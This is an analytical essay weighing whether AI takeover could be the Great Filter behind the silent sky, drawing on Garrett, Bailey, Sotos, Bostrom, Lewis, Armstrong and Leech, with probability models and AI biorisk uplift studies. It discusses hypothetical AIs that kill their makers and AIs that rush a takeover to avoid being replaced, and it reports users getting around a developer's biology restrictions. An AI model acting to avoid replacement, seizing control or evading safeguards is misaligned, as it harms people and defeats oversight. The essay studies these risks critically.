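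The apparent absence of civilisations that use the energy of a whole star or galaxy is somewhat better evidence for Garrett. Their waste heat would be visible from very far away, regardless of anyone's choice of radio equipment. But this absence shows only that such civilisations are rare or do not exist, not that AI is the reason.

### Why the machines would have to die too

The most serious problem with the model is that Garrett never explains how a superintelligence that had killed its makers would itself end. His conclusion refers to the end of both the biological civilisation and its machine successor, yet he accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. If the AI survived, it should be at least as visible as its makers were, as Centauri Dreams points out.

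A study at RAND, an American research organisation, helps show why this gap is hard to fill. Michael Vermeer, who led it, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases were more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might kill almost everyone. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

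In any of these cases, the AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep working after society had collapsed. The last ability is a problem for Garrett's model, because an AI that can hunt down the last survivors without human help must be able to power and repair itself, so there is no obvious reason it would die out afterwards.

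A nuclear war could easily destroy the data centres and chip factories that AI depends on, but the survivors' descendants would have millions of years to rebuild them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, replied to the study that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, because it could spend billions of years carrying out its plans. This is a good answer to the claim that people are too numerous and scattered to kill. But it doesn't help Garrett, because his explanation has to rule out an AI that lasts that long.

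Some disasters could in principle kill both. An AI might be capable enough to design a plague but too limited to run a power grid, or it might misjudge how much it still needed people. But almost every civilisation's AI would have to fall into this narrow range of ability and stay there until the disaster came. The disaster would also have to come early. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter that acts after a civilisation has built self-copying probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, since the probes would carry on without their makers.

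### Bailey's process of elimination

Bailey had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by ruling out other causes. He cited an estimate that natural events have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. He doubted that the origin of life was the unlikely step, because that would make the Earth special, and under the Copernican principle we should assume it is typical. He also set aside climate change and nuclear war, which left technologies that are harder to control, and he thought AI was the most likely of these. He compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species and noted that the Neanderthals died out after they met modern humans.

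An argument by elimination works only if each exclusion is sound. The estimate of natural risk concerns a species that already exists, so it has no bearing on how hard it was for life to begin or become complex, where Hanson put most of the filter. The Copernican principle cannot settle that question either, because every observer lives on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are. Bailey also expects almost any advanced AI to protect itself and gather resources. That makes AI a strong candidate for ending human control, but it does not explain well why we see no signs of other civilisations, since an AI gathering resources could itself leave visible signs.

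He supported his case with the doomsday argument, which he credits to the philosopher John Leslie. Imagine everyone who will ever live standing in line in order of birth, with you in roughly the 60 billionth place. Humanity might end after 100 billion people, or it might spread to other planets and reach a total of 10^18. Suppose you begin by thinking these equally likely. If your place is like a random draw, the chance of being among the first 60 billion is 60% in the smaller population but only 6 in 100 million in the larger one. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of expansion as

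(0.00000006 × 0.5) / (0.00000006 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0000001

This is about one in ten million. Bailey got 0.000999, or about one in a thousand, because he stated a population of 10^18 but divided by 10^14. The correction makes his conclusion 10,000 times stronger, but it also makes the method look more suspicious, since the calculation uses no information about weapons, AI or other planets.

Someone among the first billion people who thought totals of 2 billion and 100 billion equally likely could have used the same argument to give the larger total a chance of only 2%. They would have been wrong to dismiss it. Defenders can reply that most people who use the argument will be right. If everyone who ever lives bets that they are not among the first tenth of all people, 90% of them win. But this doesn't establish that you should think of yourself as a random draw from a group that includes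 people not yet born. Bailey mentions the related dispute over who counts as an observer. Some philosophers also hold that your existence is evidence for the larger population, because it contains more people you could have been. If it is ten million times as large, this makes it ten million times as likely, which exactly cancels the argument's effect and restores the even odds.

Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to think AI would end the line of human births. Another 40 billion births would take about 300 years at the present rate, and the line could end because of a plague or because people gradually stopped having children. The argument covers only human births, so machines could fill the Galaxy without affecting the result.

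### Regulation and other planets

Garrett calls for strict international regulation of AI, including military systems, and for faster progress towards settling other planets. But he thinks regulation may be impossible, because countries compete, researchers work all over the world and the technology changes faster than the law. Bailey wants governments to consider a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research, with the United States taking the lead.

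There are good reasons to regulate a dangerous technology, but the lack of signals from other civilisations adds little to them. If 10 million civilisations reached this stage and all of them failed, many presumably saw the danger and passed laws against it. The stronger the filter, the less reason there is to trust such an obvious remedy. Regulation looks more promising if Garrett is wrong about the filter and many civilisations survive AI. In either case, some rules would help, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which would directly reduce the risk of the war he describes.

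Settling other planets is a weaker defence against a superintelligence. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so hostile software could get there long before a ship, and a colony would need computers just to keep its air breathable. One commenter on Centauri Dreams expected superintelligent machines to reach any colony before the settlers did. There are early signs of machines going first. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would serve as an orbital data centre, as it prepared to ask for permission to launch up to a million of them. The company's plans may come to nothing, but nobody has comparable plans to have a million people living beyond Earth within a few years.

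Garrett's timetable is also a problem. If superintelligence arrives around 2040 and a self-sustaining colony takes a century, the colony will be too late unless regulation delays AI. But he expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, so delaying AI could also delay the colony. Another planet would be a better refuge from dangers that cannot easily follow people there, such as a nuclear war on Earth or an engineered disease released after the settlers have left, than from AI.

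## Destructive technology in many hands: a model with numbers

Garrett's model requires an AI that kills its makers and then dies out. A silent planet is easier to explain if AI never acts for itself and only makes people more capable. Tools that let one person do more have usually helped increase human control over the environment, but some people want to kill, and others make mistakes. If a technology allowed any one of a million people to start a plague that ended civilisation, machines that still relied on human operators would soon stop too.

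### Sotos's model

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, described this danger with two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation. P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether from hatred, folly or error. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y) ≈ e^(−E × P × y)

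E × P is the hazard rate, the chance per year of the catastrophe given that it has not happened yet. Dividing 0.69 by the hazard rate gives the half-life, the time in which half of all such civilisations would end.

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, put E at about 2, counting the American and Russian leaders who control large nuclear arsenals. He thought biotechnology could make it far larger. More than 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 of them published at least five. Far fewer were engineering organisms, but Sotos imagined a future in which a million hospital workers did so routinely to treat patients.

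In his main example, E is 1,000,000 and P is one in a billion, which he calls optimistic. The hazard rate is then 0.1% a year and the half-life is about 700 years. After 80 half-lives, or about 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain. That is severe enough for a Great Filter, and 56,000 years is very short compared with the history of the Galaxy. If E were ten times as large, the half-life would be about 70 years.

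Nobody has measured P, so these are illustrations, not forecasts. But they show that a tiny chance per person can become a serious danger when enough people have the means.

### When the danger grows or shrinks

The result depends heavily on the hazard rate staying constant. If E started at a million and grew by 2% a year, the half-life would fall from about 700 years to about 135, according to Sotos's formula for a growing E.

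Defences work in the other direction. Sotos counts a vaccine as lowering E, because a weapon that a vaccine can stop no longer ends civilisation. Safer laboratories and closer supervision would lower P. Only the product matters for survival. If P falls by a fraction s each year while E stays the same, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the chance of surviving for ever is

e^(−E × P / s)

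where P is the starting value. The table applies this to Sotos's example and to the version with ten times as many people:

| Yearly fall in P | Chance of surviving for ever, E = 1 million | Chance of surviving for ever, E = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |

Reducing P by 1% a year turns certain ruin into a nine in ten chance of lasting indefinitely. For only one civilisation in 10^24 to survive, P would have to fall by less than 0.002% a year, so slowly that it would take about 38,000 years to halve.

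Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defence will keep improving. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. A remedy also has to reach billions of people before the disease does, and governments have to decide to use it in time. Some attacks may have no remedy at all.

These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain always, and any constant risk is eventually fatal. But a single defence can work against many attacks, as filtered air does against germs that nobody has identified. The remaining risk could also be very small. If it were one in ten million a year, the half-life would be about 7 million years, which is long enough, on Bostrom's faster estimate, for self-copying spacecraft to reach every planet in the Galaxy.

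### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have removed those materials from ordinary life. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce, which he attributes to luck.

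Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

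His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if there is no Great Filter, since a civilisation could lose 15% of its people many times and still recover.

Punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. If the same were true of Sotos's million capable people, there would be at least a 63% chance that one or more of them belonged to this group, and P would be far higher than one in a billion. But Bostrom has no data for the figure, and people who complete years of scientific training may be less likely than others to want to destroy civilisation.

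He concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing, and in some cases strong global governance too. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Global governance would be necessary because a plague could start in the one country that refused to monitor its citizens. Such a system would take years to build, so it might have to exist before anyone knew of the invention that made it necessary.

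The obvious objection is that this could create a permanent tyranny. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government, once captured, might never permit an alternative. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

Suppose surveillance cut the risk of a civilisation-ending attack from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. If it also added more than a 0.09% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, the combined risk of the two disasters would rise. That threshold would be easy to exceed, because past tyrannies have often ended through revolt or foreign defeat, and surveillance would make both much harder. Extinction is still worse than tyranny, since living people might one day regain their freedom. A tyranny could also settle other planets, so tyranny would do little to explain why we see no alien civilisations.

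Bostrom also discusses narrower measures, such as checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored suppliers. These would stop fewer kinds of attack, but they carry much less risk of tyranny and make more sense as a first step.

### Whether AI puts the means in more hands

Only people who can carry out an entire attack count towards E. They need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, so an AI that answers questions well might raise E very little.

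The best test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers let 77 of them, chosen at random, use leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

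Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

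The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the AI. It found that the models had made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so part of the failure came from bad advice rather than the participants' lack of manual skill. A repeat of the trial with current models might find a larger effect, but nobody has published one.

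Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with beginners, which suggests that the beginners were not using them as effectively as possible. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many such test questions have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult questions thought to matter most for real risks.

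Experts disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London sees a more immediate danger in people who already have the training. She told The Guardian that AI amplifies their expertise rather than removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*.

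Some evidence of this already exists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Digi24 adds that there were five cases and that some users had found ways around the company's restrictions. The scientists' intentions are unclear, since legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics.

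Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, placed that model above CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same judgement about the newer model, partly because it still had several of the earlier model's weaknesses.

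In November, the company also kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In one exercise, teams of experts used it on hard research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold.

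CB-2 matters more for Sotos's E than CB-1. Known diseases have killed enormous numbers of people without ending civilisation, so E would grow mainly if AI helped people create something much worse. AI has probably made known weapons somewhat easier to produce, but there is no good public evidence that it has yet given anyone the means to end civilisation. Sotos would also count AI systems in E if they had those means. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

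The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a stronger effect, with AI making a fivefold difference to beginners. In Sotos's terms, doubling the hazard rate halves the half-life, but this applies only to outbreaks that end civilisation, and most outbreaks would not.

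### AI on the side of defence

The same skills can help people prevent or stop an attack. In late 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will use AI to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, and will work to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The article reports RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough, so governments should combine limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

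Some of these layers already exist. The United States has introduced new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The start-up Radical Numerics says its AI can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. AI could also help investigators trace an attack to its source, although it might help attackers design something harder to trace.

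Developers limit access too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's latest model blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for a less restricted version. This keeps E down only while the most capable models remain under such controls. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to run, people can remove its safeguards.

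Most of this evidence consists of plans and companies' own claims. The AI-designed antibiotics are more concrete, but they have worked only in mice and would not stop a virus. Detection may be more useful in the short term, because an early warning helps even when there is no drug. It isn't yet clear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but defenders have more money and can work openly. They would not need to improve very quickly, given the figures in the table.

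### Groups, survivors and exceptions

Sotos assumes that people act independently, but links between them can only lengthen the half-life unless they also raise P, as copycat attacks might. The chance that at least one person acts in a given year cannot exceed E × P, and independent actors come very close to that limit. If his million people belonged to 1,000 groups whose members always acted together, and each group had a one in a billion yearly chance of acting, the half-life would be about 700,000 years. A sudden rise in E is more worrying. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a new laboratory result to cause mass destruction, which could add thousands of capable people within days.

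The model also assumes that the first attack always succeeds, but a failed attempt might lead governments to tighten controls and prepare defences. Sotos counts a civilisation as ended once it stops communicating with the stars, so people might survive and rebuild. If only one attack in 100 ended civilisation for good, the half-life in his example would be 70,000 years instead of 700.

In an earlier model by Cooper (2013), which Sotos describes, the last survivors are hard to kill. Each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That means about 1,000 attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, because every attack also reduces the number of possible attackers. With 2% growth a year, births would roughly balance deaths from attacks once the population had fallen to about 300,000. The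 survivors would have lost most of their control over the environment long before they died out.

Differences between civilisations are a bigger problem for the filter, because they make survival more likely. Sotos points out that survival becomes less likely if P varies around the same average, but this is true of variation among people within one civilisation. Suppose one civilisation in a million is careful enough to have a hazard rate 1,000 times lower than the others. About 95% of these careful civilisations would remain after 56,000 years, so roughly one in a million of all civilisations would have survived, a billion billion times as many as Sotos's figure.

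The filter also has to work before a civilisation spreads to other stars, because after that no single plague would reach everyone. Sotos reasonably expects biotechnology to come well before interstellar settlement, but the gap has to be very long. Suppose there are a million civilisations, each facing a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. For an even chance that none of them expands, each one's chance of surviving long enough to do so must fall to about 7 in 10 million, which would take about 14,000 years in their home systems. At 1% a year, it would take about 1,400 years.

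Machines could also change the timing. If they could already maintain themselves when the fatal attack came, they might survive it. Sotos suggests that malware could destroy a machine civilisation in the same way, perhaps more easily, because designed software is likely to be less varied than living things. For that to happen, a person or machine would have to make the malware, and no part of the network could escape it.

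These difficulties do not make the danger small for people now. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, civilisation would have about a one in ten chance of ending within a century, even if most other civilisations in the Galaxy survived.

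## The objection that hostile AI would itself spread

If an engineered plague killed everybody on a planet, nothing would leave that planet afterwards. But a misaligned superintelligence that killed its makers could probably build spacecraft. If it had taken power to get resources, it would have the same reason to spread to other planets and then to other stars. Astronomers elsewhere should be able to see its expanding civilisation as easily as one run by its makers.

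The main argument against AI as the Great Filter is that a hostile AI would itself spread. Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage, and one in 1,000 would settle other stars by its own efforts. We should then expect 1,000 expanding civilisations. If one in ten of the million also lost control to an AI that spread, we should expect about 100,000 more. Frequent takeovers by AIs that spread would therefore make it harder to explain why we see no sign of expansion.

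### How the argument developed

Katja Grace (2010), in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, named two kinds of catastrophe that cannot account for any of the filter. (A light cone is the region that a signal from an event could reach, so the title refers to an AI that consumes everything it can reach.) The first kind is so big that we would not be here to wonder about the others, as would be the case if the vacuum of space were unstable and its collapse destroyed everyone in the observable universe at once. The second kind does not stop expansion, because humans could die out while something else carried on into space. Grace thought a superintelligent AI would presumably be better at colonising the stars than humans are.

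Her conclusion follows from Hanson's definition of the filter. In 1998 he described it as the obstacles between dead matter and "expanding lasting life", which for him could include machines. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, described the end point as a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales". In an earlier post about future disasters, he wrote that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

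That remark prompted Gregory Lewis to work out the consequences in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. ("Unfriendly AI" was then the usual name for a misaligned superintelligence.) If such AI made up most of a late filter, he argued, we should either see other civilisations' AIs spreading across the universe or already have been killed by one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, commented under the forum version of the post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. He added that, as far as he knew, his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, which worked on this danger, had always thought the same. Many people who fear AI therefore do not use the silent sky as evidence, although Garrett and Bailey do.

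In "The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard" (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that AI could "easily" colonise the universe once it exists, so the filter must act before a civilisation develops it. If AI is easy to build, humans are close to building it and must already have passed the filter. If AI is hard, there may still be a long period in which something else could stop them.

Armstrong's second option looks much weaker now than it did in 2014. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and even forecasters who expect much slower progress usually give timelines of decades. A filter that acts after our stage but before advanced AI would have to act within that gap. A steady danger would have to end about 13% of the remaining civilisations each year for a century to give an even chance that none of a million gets through. If the gap were only ten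 years, the figure would be about 76% each year. No known danger comes close to either rate, and civilisation has survived about eighty years of nuclear weapons, which would be extremely unlikely even at the lower one.

The weak point in Armstrong's argument is the assumption that a hostile AI could "easily" spread between stars. A probe would have to work for decades or centuries on the way to another star and then build copies of itself out of rock and ice. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has covered less than a thousandth of the distance to the nearest star, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, even on Earth. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but if travel between the stars is effectively impossible, a hostile AI would be confined to its home system like any other civilization, and the silence would not be evidence about how often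 AI takes over.

### Late filters and AI takeover

Lewis pointed out that belief in a late filter and belief in an AI takeover count against each other. If the filter is late, many civilisations have reached our stage and failed, yet we see no expanding AI from any of them. The more confident someone is that the filter is late, the less they should expect an expanding AI to be the main danger. Someone who is confident that expanding AI is the main danger should conclude that hardly any civilisations get this far, because otherwise we would see their AIs.

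An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose civilisations at our stage are equally likely to be common or so rare that we are alone. Suppose also that nearly all of them meet the same fate, and that three fates seem equally likely before we account for the silence. If civilisations are common, we would see either kind of expansion, so the silence rules both out. The last column repeats the calculation for someone who was already 99% sure that civilisations are rare.

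| Usual fate at our stage | Before looking at the sky | After finding it silent | After finding it silent, if 99% sure of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI takes over and expands | 33.3% | 25% | 33.2% |
| People or obedient AI expand | 33.3% | 25% | 33.2% |
| A disaster leaves nothing that expands | 33.3% | 50% | 33.6% |

The silence makes a hostile AI less likely, as Lewis says. But it makes a good outcome less likely by the same amount, because a galaxy full of obedient machines would be as conspicuous as one full of hostile machines, so their relative odds stay the same. The combined chance of the two bad fates rises from 67% to 75%, which makes the silence worrying overall.

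The last column shows why the argument cannot establish that AI is safe. Someone who already believes that intelligent life is extremely rare learns almost nothing from an empty sky. Lewis gave an example in which a planet has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and an intelligent species has one chance in ten of getting safely through the development of superintelligence. With about 10^22 stars in view, we would almost certainly be alone and still face a 90% chance of disaster. He nevertheless thought the silence was substantial evidence that AI accounts for a smaller share of the total danger. That is right for someone who thinks civilisations may well be common, but the evidence is weaker for someone who thinks this less likely.

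Some people have found the argument more reassuring than it should be. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless humans are unique, something must halt every civilisation before it has grown by another five to seven factors of ten. It concludes that machines that consume resources without limit are not the likely cause, and that there is "no good reason to worry about conventional x-risk" (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future) but plenty of reason to worry about the filter. This conclusion depends on humans not being unique. For that assumption the essay, like Bailey, relies on the Copernican principle, which cannot tell us how many planets produce a civilisation.

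Even if the reasoning worked, it would only replace a known danger with an unknown one. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* noted that if there were a late filter and AI did not explain it, some unidentified risk would have to be much more likely than a runaway AI. Another replied that this was a big assumption. A third did not particularly expect a bigger threat after AI and instead suspected "a hidden rarity factor", meaning that some step towards a civilisation like ours is much harder than it looks. Such a step would be an early filter, which would leave the danger from AI as large as other evidence suggests.

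Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, examined three competing rules for drawing conclusions from one's own existence. She found that under all three, human extinction could be more likely than it otherwise seems, though the result for one of them depended on further assumptions. If she is right, the argument in her blog post implies that the extra danger could come from a plague or a war, but not from an AI that goes on to spread visibly through space.

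### Evidence for both dangers at once

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) asks what people should conclude from good evidence for both a late filter and a hostile AI. He treats the two dangers as anti-correlated, and his models assume that at most one is real. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both than for only one.

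An example with invented numbers shows one way that could happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is the real danger, a 30% chance that a late filter is, and a 40% chance that neither is. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the researchers who study these questions are reliable. If they are reliable, they find evidence only of a danger that is real. If they are unreliable, they are equally likely to report no danger, AI, the filter or both, whatever the truth is.

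If they report only the danger from AI, they are probably reliable, and the chance that humanity faces neither danger drops from 40% to about 7%. If they report both dangers, they must be unreliable, because the two reports cannot both be true. Their work then provides no evidence, and the chance of facing neither danger returns to 40%.

The result changes if the evidence comes from two separate methods. Suppose each method is ten times as likely to produce a warning when its danger is real as when it is not. A warning of one danger lowers the chance of facing neither from 40% to about 11%, and a warning of the other lowers it to about 6%. Contradictory warnings are therefore reassuring only if they give people a reason to distrust the source of both, which explains why Miller says "possibly". The evidence that AI could be dangerous comes largely from experiments and incidents with real systems,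 while the evidence for a late filter comes from astronomy and biology. These sources are fairly separate, so the conflict offers little reassurance.

Miller's assumption also fails if a hostile AI could take over and then leave behind nothing that expands. Its takeover would then be a late filter.

### Leech's three exceptions

That possibility came up on 11 June 2026, in a public exchange between the economist Ben Golub, the forecaster Nathan Young, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and the researcher Gavin Leech. Sandberg, one of the authors of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, cited Miller's paper for the tension between the two dangers. Leech listed three ways in which a takeover might not lead to expansion, and gave each a chance that he admitted was made up:

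- AI weapons destroy the biosphere and the AIs cannot recover (20%).
- A rushed takeover destroys both the AIs and their makers (5%).
- Unambitious AIs hold back ambitious ones (2%).

The first exception requires machines to depend on a biosphere. They do not eat or breathe, so its loss would hurt them mainly by killing the people who ran their mines, power stations and chip factories. The AIs would therefore have to control weapons that could ruin a planet before they could run an economy without human help. Garrett's model requires the same narrow range of ability, which is believable for one unlucky civilisation.

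The damage would also have to be permanent. Hanson, in *Two Types of Future Filters*, argues that a disaster which leaves enough life is only a delay, because advanced life could evolve again within 1.5 billion years. Earth may not have that long, since the brightening Sun will probably make it too hot for complex life in about a billion years, but planets around smaller stars would have far more time. If intelligence is so hard to evolve that it would probably never evolve a second time, few planets would have produced it in the first place, and the filter would be mostly early. For all these reasons, 20% seems high.

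An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might attempt a takeover before it was ready, because waiting would mean losing its chance. But a failed attempt would usually end with people switching the system off. An AI that destroyed both sides would again have to fall within that narrow range of ability. This makes Leech's 5% easier to accept, although the first two exceptions overlap so much that separate figures for them may not mean much.

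In the third case, the AIs survive but most do not aim to spread, and they stop the few that do. They would have to keep this up for billions of years, because a single escaped probe could start an expansion. People might live quite well in this case, but they would die in the first two.

### Ten civilisations with independent fates

The three chances add up to 27%, if at most one of the exceptions can happen to any civilisation. If n civilisations have each lost control to AI, and their fates are independent, the chance that none of those AIs expanded is

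0.27^n

On Leech's figures, the chance that hostile AI died out every time without our knowing is 27% for one other civilisation, about 7% for two, and about 2 in a million for ten. It could easily have happened once, but it is almost impossible that it happened all ten times.

The formula assumes that all n civilisations had an AI takeover. If some kept control and settled other stars, silence would be less likely still. The formula also treats the 27% as an independent chance for each civilisation. But most of the uncertainty in a made-up figure is about how the world works. Nobody knows whether AIs with planet-destroying weapons usually come before AIs that can maintain themselves, and the answer might be much the same everywhere.

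In the extreme case, there is a 27% chance that some fact about technology makes every AI takeover destroy itself, and a 73% chance that takeovers never do. The probability of silence is then 27% whether there are ten civilisations or a million, because the 27% reflects our ignorance of a single fact that applies to all of them. If it were instead each takeover's separate chance of destroying itself, the probability of silence would fall with every additional civilisation.

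### One unknown chance for everyone

A less extreme assumption is that every civilisation faces the same chance, p, that a takeover leaves nothing expanding, but we have no idea what p is. Treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance that all n takeovers leave nothing is p^n, and averaging over all the possible values gives

∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

We can see this without calculus. We draw a random number between 0 and 1 for p, and another for each of the n civilisations. A civilisation's AI fails to expand if its number is lower than p, so all of them fail only if p is the highest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that all fail is 1 in n + 1.

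| AI takeovers elsewhere | Chance of silence with independent fates at 27% | Chance of silence with one shared, unknown p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 9% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^57 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 1 in 10^568,000 | 0.0001% |

With ten civilisations, silence is about 44,000 times as likely under a shared, unknown chance of failure as under Leech's independent 27%. Part of the gap arises because the unknown chance averages 50%, which is higher than 27%. But even if each civilisation independently had a 50% chance of failure, all ten would fail with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 11 for the shared version. AI takeovers that destroy themselves therefore explain the silence better if they fail from a common cause than if they fail through a long run of separate accidents.

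Such a cause would have to come from something all civilisations share. Physics is the same everywhere, and rivalry may be nearly as widespread. If rivals always rush AI into weapons, as Garrett expects, and if self-maintaining factories are always much harder to build than weapons, Leech's first exception might occur in a large proportion of civilisations. The second might too, if competition always leads AI systems to expect early replacement. Details such as which country is ahead, or how long a leader hesitates, would differ from planet to planet.

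Like any late filter, a common cause must also have almost no exceptions. In the last row of the table, nearly all of the small chance of silence comes from values of p within a few millionths of 1. It is much easier to think of reasons why many hostile AIs would destroy themselves than to think of one that would apply so reliably to species with different bodies, planets and politics.

A shared chance would also let us learn about our own fate from that of other civilisations. If ten takeovers elsewhere had left nothing expanding, and we knew only that, the chance that the next one would do the same would be 11 in 12, or about 92%. If the chances were independent and we already knew them, we would learn nothing new about the eleventh takeover from the first ten.

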